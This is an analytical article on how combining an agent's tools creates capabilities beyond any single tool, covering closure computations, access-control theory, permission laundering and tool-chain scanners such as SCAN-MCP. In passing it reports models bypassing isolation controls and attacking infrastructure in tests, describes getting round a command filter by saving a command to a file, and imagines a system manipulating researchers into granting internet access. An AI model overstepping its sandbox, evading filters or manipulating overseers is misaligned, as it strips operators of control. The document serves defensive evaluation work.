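# Measuring what an AI agent can do when its tools are combined

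## Agents, tools and three meanings of capability

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. In an agent, the software carries out the actions specified in the model's output and adds the results to its input, so that the model can use them to select the next action. Agents now write software, research questions on the web and work with people's files and calendars.

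People who deploy an agent can usually list its tools, but it is much harder for them to say what the agent could do with those tools. The agent can use one tool's output as another's input, and some tools, especially browsers, give it access to other tools that aren't on the list. Developers want to measure this larger set of abilities to know what their product can do, and evaluators want to find dangerous abilities before release. Both rely on several terms that the literature uses loosely, starting with "agent".

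Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told a US government standards body that the term "agent" has no settled definition, and offered a working definition of agents as systems that can decide what actions to take and then take them. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, look instead at what a bare model lacks, which is at least memory that lasts from one run to the next and tools to act with. Some authors call the software that supplies these things a harness, others call it a scaffold, and a few use the two words for different parts. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the harness runs the loop and the scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services. The broad sense of "scaffold", which covers everything around the model (prompts, loop, memory and tool interfaces), is the useful one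 for asking what the whole system can do.

### One task, step by step

To the model, a tool is a function with a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs. Suppose an agent has three tools, all taken from examples in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026): one reports the weather in a given place, one opens a basket at an online shop, and one adds a product to a basket. The user asks the agent to add a pair of sunglasses to the basket unless it is raining in New York.

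The scaffold assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the user's request. The model responds with short structured text that names the weather tool and the location "New York". This text has no effect until the scaffold recognises it as a call and runs the function. The scaffold then adds the result (72°F, partly cloudy) to the input and runs the model again. Since there is no rain, the model calls the tool that opens a basket, and the shop's server returns an identifier, bsk_a1b2c3. The model copies that identifier into a third call, which adds the sunglasses. When the confirmation comes back, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the user and the loop ends.

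The third call had to follow the second because adding an item requires a basket identifier, which the second call created. A sequence of calls in which earlier results make later ones possible or useful is a tool chain. This chain is short and harmless, but identifiers sometimes give access to more valuable things than a basket. According to the specification, if a server does not check who is calling, such an identifier necessarily works as a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it.

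Scaffolds used in practice add steps to this loop but keep its basic structure. After each tool result, the scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length of the accumulated text and condenses it if it is too long. Its tools include file operations, a shell (a command line for running programs), web search and a tool that starts additional agents.

The three example tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that it created the standard because every new data source had needed its own custom connection. A service runs a server that offers tools, and the scaffold contains a client that requests the server's list of tools and passes on the model's calls. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main software kits close to half a billion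 times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

The standard allows a server's tool list to change over time and to differ according to the credentials the client presents. It also allows a tool to return a link to a file or other resource that the server's own list of resources omits. Even an accurate snapshot of the tools can therefore give an incomplete picture of an agent's abilities, because it can leave out resources the tools lead to.

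*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced from a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. It also sorts agent systems by access, based on whether their tools can only read or can also change things, and whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. Looking things up in an internal document store is a mild case, and operating a whole computer connected to the open internet is at the other extreme. These categories are sensible, but they describe kinds of access and don't cover what several tools can do together. For example, the action category includes tools for logging in and for using a digital wallet, which matter almost entirely because of what they give an agent access to.

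### Sandboxes, permissions and affordances

Developers limit agents mainly through sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and processes the agent can reach. Permissions are rules about which actions inside that boundary the agent may take automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Gertler and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that does research through a browser. Its sandbox lets it reach certain web domains and one project folder, and prevents it from running downloaded files. Its permissions let it search and read freely but require the user's approval before it signs in, uploads a file or submits a form.

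Isolation and permissions can fail separately. A perfectly isolated agent can still delete the user's work inside its own folder, which is a failure of permissions. Once a process escapes its sandbox, no approval rule will contain it.

An instruction in the prompt is weaker than either. An agent told "do not upload files" is still able to upload them unless other software blocks the upload.

Tools are only part of what an agent has to work with. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues adopted the term "affordances" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) for any means of affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer it. By this definition, a browser is an affordance, and so is a password left in a readable file or a person who answers the agent's messages, whether or not anyone meant to provide it.

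Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control over AI from the same organisation, Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions. An agent may have technical access to a social media site, which lets it read posts, but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. They advise deployers to consider every action an affordance could enable before granting it, and then to narrow it through permissions. This advice is sound, but deployers have a great many actions to consider when affordances combine.

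### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to pull apart three things people mean when they say that an AI system "can" do something.

A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, including ones it could never obtain. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A trained chatbot stored on a disk and not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capabilities. A running model without an internet connection may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual capability.

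Reachable capabilities lie between the two. They consist of the contextual capabilities plus anything the system could do with affordances it could eventually make available to itself from its current position. In the framework's example, a system such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can navigate to a calculator and get the sum that way. Six-digit addition is then a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

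Let *B(A)* be the set of things a system could do with affordances *A*, and let *A₀* be the affordances it has now. Its contextual capabilities are *B(A₀)*. Its reachable capabilities are the union of *B(A)* over every *A* it could arrive at starting from *A₀*, and its absolute capabilities are the union over every possible *A*. Each set contains the one before it. Connecting a model to the internet enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. Training on a fixed body of text may greatly enlarge the absolute set, even while the model can do nothing except predict the next batch of text.

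The calculator example reflects the models of 2023, and current ones can add six-digit numbers without a website. The example is also ambiguous. The agent already has a browser, so opening a calculator page could count as using the browser, which would make the addition a contextual capability all along, or as acquiring a new affordance. The definitions do not settle this, because they do not specify how finely to count affordances or how many steps "right now" allows. The question hardly arises with a single-purpose tool like the weather function, but it arises constantly with a browser or a shell, since much of the value of such a tool lies in the other tools it leads to.

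The wider set is usually the greater concern for risk. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system that can interact with the world only through a terminal researchers use to talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are very large if it can manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access.

The framework treats affordances and absolute capabilities as independent, but it also counts prompts and retrieval databases as parts of the system that, when changed, can change its absolute capabilities. A tool normally comes with a description that teaches the model how to use it, so granting the tool can change both at once. A manual that the agent finds while browsing can do the same. The distinction is still useful for thinking about an agent, but an experimenter who adds a tool and sees a higher score cannot assume that only the affordances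 changed.

### Being able and being inclined

A capability also differs from a propensity, which is a tendency to do one thing rather than another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined to produce harmful content. Users who "jailbroke" it, by finding prompts that got round the refusals, showed that it had been able to produce such content all along. Stix and colleagues define a capability as what a system can do when well resourced and prompted to its best performance, and a propensity as what it tends to do in real deployment.

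Evaluators can establish a capability by finding a single setting in which the system shows the behavior. To establish a propensity, they need a representative sample of the settings the system will encounter, which is far harder to assemble.

Propensities also depend on the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues report that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation of this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the measured propensity to attack systems outside the assigned task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with a production scaffold and system prompt instead of the research set-up. This figure comes from a single evaluation, but it shows how misleading it would be to quote a propensity without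 describing the model's set-up. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities.

### When a success counts as an ability

Philosophers have long argued over what it takes for a person to be able to do something, and Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt that debate to models. They argue that a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a model has a capability. A program that picks every word at random will occasionally produce a correct answer, and a poor prompt can hide a skill that a model does have.

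Even reliable success can mislead if it is a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional test, by which a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. An evaluator can check whether the model is attempting addition by changing the question. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not.

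The coincidence problem arises in practice when an agent has a browser. If the agent solves a test problem by finding the published solution, it has shown a real ability to search, but that may not be the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general ability from one specific to a deployment. If an agent will only ever meet problems with published solutions, it can solve them in the sense its deployer cares about. Harding and Sharadin also let the required reliability vary with the stakes, since a single success may be cause for concern with some harmful behaviours.

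Their phrase "some background conditions" implies that, to prove a model lacks an ability, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt and scaffold that might bring it out. Sharkey and colleagues, writing about auditing, likewise conclude that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot conclusively show that it is absent.

### A list of tools and a set of outcomes

An agent's nominal grant is the list of tools and permissions that developers or evaluators intend it to have. They want to know what outcomes the agent can bring about, and the list does not determine these. Anthropic's submission gives two hypothetical cases. In one, an agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the other, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public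 information and offer letters in shared storage. Both agents stay within their permissions, and no single entry in either grant would have alerted a reviewer.

An estimate of the set of outcomes can be wrong in several ways. The evaluator may overlook a tool chain. For example, a reviewer might check a calendar for scheduling errors without considering that it can also carry messages. Even if the evaluator knows about the chain, the test may fail to draw out the model's skill in following it, so that a low score understates what the model can do.

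The agent in the test may also have different equipment from the agent in use. On a set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. In a more careful comparison on 169 software tasks, changing only the scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Such a mismatch can make a test result too low or too high, depending on which set-up is better equipped. It can also arise after the test, when a server the agent relies on adds a tool.

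## How combining tools creates new capabilities

A reviewer can work out what an agent can do with a combination of tools by listing each tool's preconditions and effects. Preconditions are the facts about the agent's situation that must hold before a call can succeed, and effects are the facts that a successful call adds. Some of these facts concern data the agent holds, such as a colleague's email address, and others concern rights, such as permission to edit a certain calendar.

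Suppose, for now, that the agent never loses anything it has gained. Let *F(0)* be the facts at the start. In each round, the reviewer looks for every tool whose preconditions the agent already satisfies and adds that tool's effects:

*F(i+1)* = *F(i)* ∪ the effects of every tool whose preconditions all lie in *F(i)*

The computation ends with the first round that adds no new facts. The final set, called a fixed point or the closure of *F(0)*, contains every fact the agent could obtain through any sequence of calls. The order of calls doesn't affect this set, because a call that is possible now stays possible later. If the number of possible facts is finite, the computation must end, because every round before the last adds at least one.

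### An office assistant

One example is an agent with a staff directory, a shared calendar and code execution. The calendar has two rows in the table because the agent can both read it and write to it.

| Tool | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Team's name | Members' calendar addresses and time zones |
| Shared calendar (reading) | Calendar addresses | Busy times |
| Code execution | Busy times and time zones | An hour when everyone is free |
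| Shared calendar (writing) | Calendar addresses and a free hour | A booked meeting |

A user asks for a meeting with the design team, so *F(0)* contains only the team's name. In the first round, only the directory can run, and it adds the members' addresses and time zones. In the second, the calendar returns their busy times. In the third, a short program compares those times and finds an hour that suits everyone. The fourth round adds the booking, and the fifth adds nothing.

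No single tool could have arranged the meeting. The directory provides only addresses, the calendar needs those addresses to look up people's busy times, and the program needs the busy times to compare them. Removing any one tool would eliminate the whole result, so the contributions measured by removing one tool at a time would not add up to the total.

The table leaves out the language model, which is in effect one more tool. The model can compare four people's calendars by reading them, so for a small team the agent could manage without code. The model's precondition is any text in its input and its effect is whatever it can infer from that text, so nobody can fill in its row exactly.

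The code row is also too narrow. Its program finds a free hour only because the table's author had a meeting in mind. If the calendar shows who attends each event, another program could count how often colleagues meet and map which teams work together. Few people would expect that map from a list of tools containing only a directory, a calendar and code execution.

### Tools that require several things at once

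*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) develops the same computation for AI agents. In the main example, a travel agent starts with two abilities, parsing a request and retrieving the customer's profile. After at most five rounds of applying eight rules, it has all twelve abilities in the model. The last one it gains is a discounted bundle, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote together.

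Combinations are hard to judge from their parts when a tool requires more than one fact. If every tool had a single precondition, two agents that pooled their facts could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone. But if one agent holds *a*, another holds *b*, and a tool requires both to yield *c*, the agents can reach *c* only by pooling their facts. The closure of *A ∪ B*, where *A* and *B* are the agents' sets of facts, can therefore be larger than the union of the closures of *A* and *B*.

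Spera correctly concludes that checking components one by one cannot guarantee the safety of the whole. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The same pattern appears in ordinary commerce. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) describes a telephone company whose billing agent and service agent, working in a joint session, can reach certain sales goals that neither could reach separately.

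Joint requirements are common, at least in benchmarks. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs from two public collections. Those collections were built to exercise several tools at once, so the share in everyday use could be quite different.

A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the computation is equivalent to evaluating a program in a simple form of Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules. One of the two lists the paper defines contains the emergent capabilities, meaning those that no chain of single-precondition tools would reach. In the office example, these are the free hour and the booked meeting.

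The other list contains near misses, which are single missing facts that would let another tool run. If a room-booking tool required a free hour and a list of rooms, and the agent had only the free hour, the list of rooms would be a near miss. Spera leaves out any addition that would lead to a forbidden outcome, because the aim is to find safe ways to extend an agent. A reviewer looking for danger would want to see those additions.

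### Why nobody can list the chains

A reviewer might want to list and inspect every possible sequence of tool calls. With 20 tools, there are 20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴, or 168,420, sequences of up to four calls. Most of these make no sense because few tools can use a given tool's output, such as a weather report. If each tool's output works as input for only three others, the count falls to 20 + 60 + 180 + 540, or 800, which a team could read given enough time.

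For sequences of up to ten calls, requiring compatibility reduces the possibilities from about 10.8 trillion to 590,480, but the number still triples with each additional call. Both counts are too low. They treat every use of a tool as the same call, although a search tool accepts an unlimited number of queries. They also account only for results passed from one call to the next, whereas the program in the office example uses results from two earlier calls.

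Real catalogues can be far larger than 20 tools. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) cites a commercial gateway with up to 3,616 tools, which makes about 13 million ordered pairs, and longer sequences add more. Reading the tools' source code does not reveal which pairs matter. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Smith in Action* that the tools in a pair do not call each other. The agent or its user combines them at run time.

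The fixed-point computation does not need the list. With 20 rules, it makes at most 210 checks: 20 in the first round, 19 in the next if only one tool ran, and so on down to one. It finds all the attainable facts but only one route to each. That is enough to establish whether the agent could obtain something, but a defender who wants to close every route also needs to find the others.

### Code execution and browsing

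A narrow tool takes up one row in a table, but code execution would need a row for every program the agent could write. Each round of the computation adds the output of any program run on the data the agent already holds, including outputs from earlier rounds. The set of possible facts is no longer finite, so the computation may never end.

In a sandbox without network access, a program's output depends only on its input, apart from things like the clock and random numbers. Code therefore cannot tell the agent anything about the outside world that its data did not already determine. It can still create a risk within this limit. In Anthropic's salary example, the budgets and offer letters already determined the answer, and the organisation was relying on nobody doing the calculation.

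Open-ended tools also weaken the checks around them. Zha and colleagues describe a server that screens the text of each command for forbidden words and separately lets the agent save files. The screen does not check the contents of a file that a command runs, so the agent can save a forbidden command in a file and then run the file. Each tool looks ordinary when listed in a table, and the screen works as designed.

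Browsing is open-ended in another way. The agent needs only a web address, and what it can do there depends on the service, which might be a train timetable, a currency converter or a form that creates an account. Other people wrote these services and can change how they work at any time. Unlike running code in a closed sandbox, browsing can give an agent new facts about the world, new access rights and new tools, such as the calculator in Sharkey and colleagues' example.

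An agent with both web access and code execution can download a program it has just read about and run it on files it already holds. A list of those two tools therefore gives hardly any information about what the agent can do by combining them.

### When the tool set grows

So far the table of tools has stayed fixed while the facts accumulated, but agents that install software also change the table. The model can represent this by treating "the agent has tool *t*" as a fact and adding it to the preconditions of every rule for *t*. Installing a tool is then an ordinary rule with that fact as its effect.

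If the agent can install only from a fixed catalogue, the set of facts remains finite and the computation works as before. The computation also distinguishes contextual from reachable capabilities more precisely than Sharkey and colleagues did. Without the installation rules, it yields something close to the agent's contextual capabilities, and adding those rules yields the reachable ones. The distinction still depends on which rules the analyst classes as installation, but that choice is now explicit.

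An agent that writes its own tools has no fixed catalogue of them, since each new program can help it write the next. If it can start other agents, it also adds parties that may hold rights of their own. An analyst can keep the model finite by naming the outcomes that matter in advance and judging whether some program could derive each one from the available data. This method relies on human judgement for much of what the model was supposed to compute.

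### Whether a right can leak

Computer scientists faced the problem of a growing system long before AI agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's access controls as a matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights to the object, such as reading or owning it.

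Each command checks whether certain rights are present in the matrix and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one example, a process named Sam creates two files and gives another process, Joe, the right to execute one and read the other. Starting from a given matrix, a system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands could ever put that right in a cell that lacked it.

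Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every system. Their proof makes a protection system imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next. Rights record the symbol in each cell, the machine's state and the position of its reading head. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever reaches that state, so none can decide whether the right leaks.

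Assuming that nothing is ever lost, as the fixed-point model does, is not enough to make the question decidable. According to Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo later showed that it stays undecidable even when no command can delete a right or destroy a subject or object. The fixed-point method works because its facts are finite in number as well as permanent.

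If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can always find the answer. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but every known general method can take exponential time.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original paper's proof about a restricted class of systems and another in its claim that two versions of the question are equivalent. The main theorem still holds, and they extended it to several other definitions of safety.

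An agent that can create accounts, start other agents and pass rights between them may have everything the theorem's proof requires. If so, no program can correctly check every possible configuration of such agents.

Despite this result, a deployer may well be able to prove that one specific agent cannot obtain one specific right. Harrison and colleagues compared the result to a known one about grammars: no algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, yet people prove particular grammars unambiguous. A checker can also remain useful by answering "possibly unsafe" whenever it cannot tell. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* criticise later writers who applied the theorem to a whole family of real access controls.

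The analysis also depends on whom the analyst trusts. The owner of a file can always give it away, so Harrison and colleagues suggested removing reliable subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right could leak. The Purdue slides include the objection that this also removes possible attacks. This objection is serious for agents because an employee who approves an agent's requests may be reliable in the sense of meaning no harm, but a persuasive message might still get them to approve.

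### A model with quick answers

The question becomes much easier when the rules are simple, as in the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) presents the model as a response to the undecidability theorem. The model represents a system as a graph in which arrows labelled with rights connect subjects and objects. A subject with the "take" right over another party can acquire any right that party holds, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other party any right of its own. Subjects can also create new parties and give up rights they hold.

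When every party is an active subject, one party can obtain a right exactly when it is linked to a holder of that right by a path of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can check this, and the more complicated version with passive objects, in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new parties without limit.

Suppose an office assistant has the take right over a scheduling service that can edit every calendar in the company. The graph shows that the assistant can then edit every calendar too, even if its own grant covers only one.

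But real agent platforms rarely fit the four rules. They have credentials that expire, approvals that cover a single action, and rights that apply to one folder. A quick answer from the graph holds for the platform only if the graph describes the platform correctly.

Snyder also analyzes theft and conspiracy, and both analyses suit agents well. Theft, in the model, means obtaining a right without any original owner granting it, although an owner may unwittingly help in other ways. For conspiracy, Snyder counts the fewest subjects who must act to transfer a right. An evaluator would want to know whether an agent can complete a path alone or needs a person to take one of the steps.

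### Actions that undo earlier ones

The problem changes again if we drop the assumption that facts are never lost. Suppose only one hour is free this week, and it could be used for either a budget review or a training session. Once the agent books one, the hour is no longer free. The closure correctly contains both meetings, since the agent could arrange either, but it would also contain any outcome that requires both, which the agent cannot achieve.

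Researchers in automated planning make this simplification on purpose. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business processes, computes the same kind of fixed point over sets of facts to guide its search. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) justifies the simplification by explaining that any plan that works in reality also works when nothing is ever lost. An outcome that no plan can reach under the simplification therefore can't be reached in reality either.

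This makes the closure an upper bound, which a safety argument needs. The bound holds only if the table lists every effect of every tool, which is hard to ensure. For example, if the calendar row omitted the invitation's description field, the table would miss a way to send messages.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, determined how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists under various restrictions. If actions only require facts to be present and only add facts, a computer can decide quickly. If actions can also require a fact to be absent, order matters, because using one tool can add a fact that blocks another. The problem then becomes NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed plan quickly but may take very long to find one. If actions can also remove facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with at most two preconditions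 and two effects per action.

Plans can also become long when actions can remove facts as well as add them. If no action removes a fact, the shortest plan has at most one step per fact. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, studied actions that each test one fact and change one fact. They found a problem with six facts whose shortest solution takes 39 actions, and they verified by computer that no six-fact problem of this type requires more. An evaluator who stops an agent after a few dozen calls may therefore miss outcomes that the agent could reach with more.

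These results are about the worst case, and most office work is far easier. When a problem really is that hard, it is also hard for the agent, which has no better general method than the evaluator. An outcome that requires an astronomically long plan poses little practical danger.

Still, an evaluator who wants to certify safety must rule out every unsafe path, while an agent needs to find only one. Harrison and colleagues noticed a similar difference in a restricted class of systems. A short list of commands is enough to prove that an access right can leak, but they thought that probably no proof method could guarantee a short proof that a right cannot leak.

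### Permission laundering

The access-control theorems concern the movement of rights, but an agent can cause trouble without acquiring any. Bishop gives the example of a user who is shown a document they have no authority to read, and so gains the information without gaining the right to read it. The take-grant model has separate rules for such cases. If one party can read a source and write to a destination, anyone who reads the destination can in effect read the source. Much of what people ask office agents to do involves reading from one place and writing to another in this way.

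In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "permission laundering" for a failure in which every tool call passes its own permission check but the combined effect violates the organisation's policy. In their example, a user asks an agent to prepare an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission for each of the four calls, but the email sends out salary data meant for internal use.

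The definition of laundering does not require anyone to act maliciously. Nobody in the example attacked the system, and the user may have wanted only a good summary. Laundering can also happen without information leaving the organisation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database tool that handles confidential records and a planning tool approved only for less sensitive internal material. Each tool works properly by itself, but when the agent passes the records to the planning tool, they no longer have the protection the organisation requires for them.

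In the fixed-point model, the closure contains a forbidden fact even though the agent is permitted to make every call that leads to it. An audit that checked only whether the agent could gain a new right would miss this.

The definition assumes a policy about combined effects. In the salary example, that policy is easy to supply because almost any company would object. In other cases nobody has considered the combination, and it is unclear whether the agent has broken a rule or exposed the lack of one. For example, if an organisation mapped working relationships from its calendars, staff might disagree about whether anyone had permitted it. Evaluators who count cases of permission laundering therefore have to state which policy they are applying, since the list of tools does not contain one.

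### A path and an agent that finds it

The closure shows that a path exists, but an agent may not find it. Finding one can be hard even in pure planning. *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* deals with problems where a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists but may need much longer to produce one, partly because the plan can be very long.

In the fixed-point model, the gap is small for the evaluator, who has the full table of preconditions and effects, because the order in which the tools first become usable already forms a plan. The agent has only descriptions in ordinary language, which may be vague or wrong, and has to guess what a call will return. It also has to think of using the calendar's output in a program, even though neither tool's description mentions the other.

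The agent then has to carry out the plan. If each call in a chain of 20 succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about 36% of the time. Allowing one retry per call raises this to 95%. The improvement comes from the scaffold, since the tools and their closure are the same in both cases.

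## Mapping a tool set by analysing the tools

A person who knows an office can write a table of preconditions and effects for three tools in a few minutes, but public directories list tens of thousands of tools by unconnected developers. Researchers have therefore built programs that fill in such tables automatically through static analysis, which means examining software without running it. The programs read each tool's source code or description, identify its inputs and effects, and look for combinations. Because no agent has to run, this method can cover far more tools than testing could.

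### From source code to chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a system to look for security flaws in Model Context Protocol servers, including flaws that involve several tools. Suppose a server for circulating reports has three tools connected only by a shared folder: one downloads a document from a web address into the folder, another converts documents in the folder to PDF, and a third emails a file from it.

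SCAN-MCP begins by finding the function that implements each tool. This can be difficult because servers use many programming languages and declare their tools in many ways. A language model proposes a function, and ordinary code checks that it is in the server's own files, has a visible connection to the tool's declaration and appears at the stated location. SCAN-MCP then collects that function and the local functions it calls. It records calls to outside libraries but does not follow them.

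A model then describes each tool in the same format, with a short summary, a list of sources and a list of sinks. A source is a point where data enters, such as a user's input or a file the tool reads. A sink is an operation with an effect, such as writing a file, contacting a network or running a command. Each source and sink has a type from a fixed list. The downloader has a web address as a source and a file write as a sink, while the mailer has a file read as a source and a network request as a sink.

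The tools then become the nodes of a directed graph. For every ordered pair, the model judges whether the first tool could supply data to the second (a dataflow link) or make the second usable (an enablement link). The three report tools form six ordered pairs. The model should link the downloader to the converter, the converter to the mailer, and the downloader directly to the mailer, because the mailer can send any file in the folder.

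SCAN-MCP searches this graph for chains that start with a tool that accepts untrusted input and end with one that can affect the server or send data over a network. A chain can contain at most four tools, cannot repeat a tool, and must have at least one link that carries data. Both routes from the downloader to the mailer qualify. For each chain, the model drafts a sequence of calls and describes an effect that a tester should see if the chain works.

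The limit of four tools keeps the search manageable, but booking a meeting in the office example already takes four calls. The graph is also cruder than the fixed-point model, because a link means only that one tool could supply something another needs. If the mailer also required an approval code that no tool could provide, the closure would exclude the email, but the graph would still contain the chain and a later step would have to reject it.

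### What SCAN-MCP found

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It could not find the function behind 9,654 of the tools and left them out. The scan produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) described chains. Most of these have not been tested, so they are leads. Some also overlap, and merging those that share a final tool and a type of flaw leaves 6,848 groups of chains.

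The researchers sampled 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them by hand in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. They counted a report as unconfirmed if they could not test it, for example because a login was unavailable.

For the 19 confirmed chains, they also tried the last tool alone, starting from the same state and using various inputs. It never produced the effect, so the earlier calls had contributed something. This does not prove that every call was necessary, because nine of the 20 chain reports involved three or four tools and the control removed all the earlier ones together.

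Twenty reports are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, 19 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, and they may not be independent, because the 19 came from only nine servers. None of the 20 came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of the chain reports in the full scan. The scan's accuracy on the largest tool sets is therefore unknown.

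SCAN-MCP also discards proposals with too little support in the code. When Zha and colleagues switched off these filters, the sample yielded 96 chain reports instead of 20, and testers confirmed 27 instead of 19. The filters had removed 68 reports that testers could not confirm, but also eight real chains.

### Reading descriptions instead of code

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. In the first stage, a language model read the name, description and input format that developers had written for each tool, alongside those of the other tools on the same server. It flagged any tool that appeared able to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. It flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%.

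The team then tested the flagged tools in an agent application, with prompts that named each tool and, where possible, with harmless test data they could recognise in the results. They confirmed 1,062 tools, 8.7% of the total and fewer than one in five of those flagged.

This is consistent with the classifier's accuracy, which was measured against the judgement of three human reviewers who had the same descriptions. When the model read descriptions, the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the positive labels it gave (its precision), and it gave 98.0% of the labels they thought it should have given (its recall). The model and the reviewers mostly agreed about what the descriptions promised, but neither could tell from the descriptions whether the tools worked. The reviewers also saw the model's label and reasoning before deciding, which probably increased the agreement. When the model judged records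 of tools that had run, its precision was 95.1% and its recall 98.8%, again compared with reviewers.

At 85.5% precision, mislabelling would account for about 820 of the 4,604 tools that the team flagged but did not confirm. Many of the others may work for someone with the right account. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for example because the service required a credit card or an enterprise login. Others depended on elaborate set-ups or ran unreliably even when configured correctly. The figure of 1,062 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many tools have these abilities.

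Running tools also takes much longer than reading about them. The census needed 255 hours of automated work and 214 hours of human checking. SCAN-MCP's first stage cost about $0.007 per tool, or an estimated $631 for all 90,200.

### Labels for tools

The census used only three labels, which were enough for its purpose but show little about how tools fit together. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must treat these marks as unreliable hints unless they trust the server, and unmarked tools get the most cautious defaults.

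Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) needed more detailed labels to build DecompBench, the agent safety benchmark presented in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They catalogued 335 capabilities, each a single action such as querying a database or posting a message. Each capability has one or more of ten role tags, which determine the positions it can fill in a workflow. It also has an action type (read, write, delete, execute, send, query or aggregate) and labels for the kinds of data it takes in and puts out.

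A program can use these labels to assemble workflows by itself. If the output of one step doesn't fit the input of the next, the program inserts a data-processing capability to convert it. Every capability in the catalogue is neutral on its own, so any harm in a workflow comes from the combination and from the particular files or values used.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on the security of open agent systems, classifies tools by what they can affect. It lists nine capability surfaces: the filesystem, shell and processes, the network, the browser, credentials, cloud resources, code repositories, memory stores and physical actuators. A single call can expose several of these. The table applies the surfaces to a small set of office tools and adds DecompBench's action types for comparison.

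| Tool | Capability surfaces | Action types |
|---|---|---|
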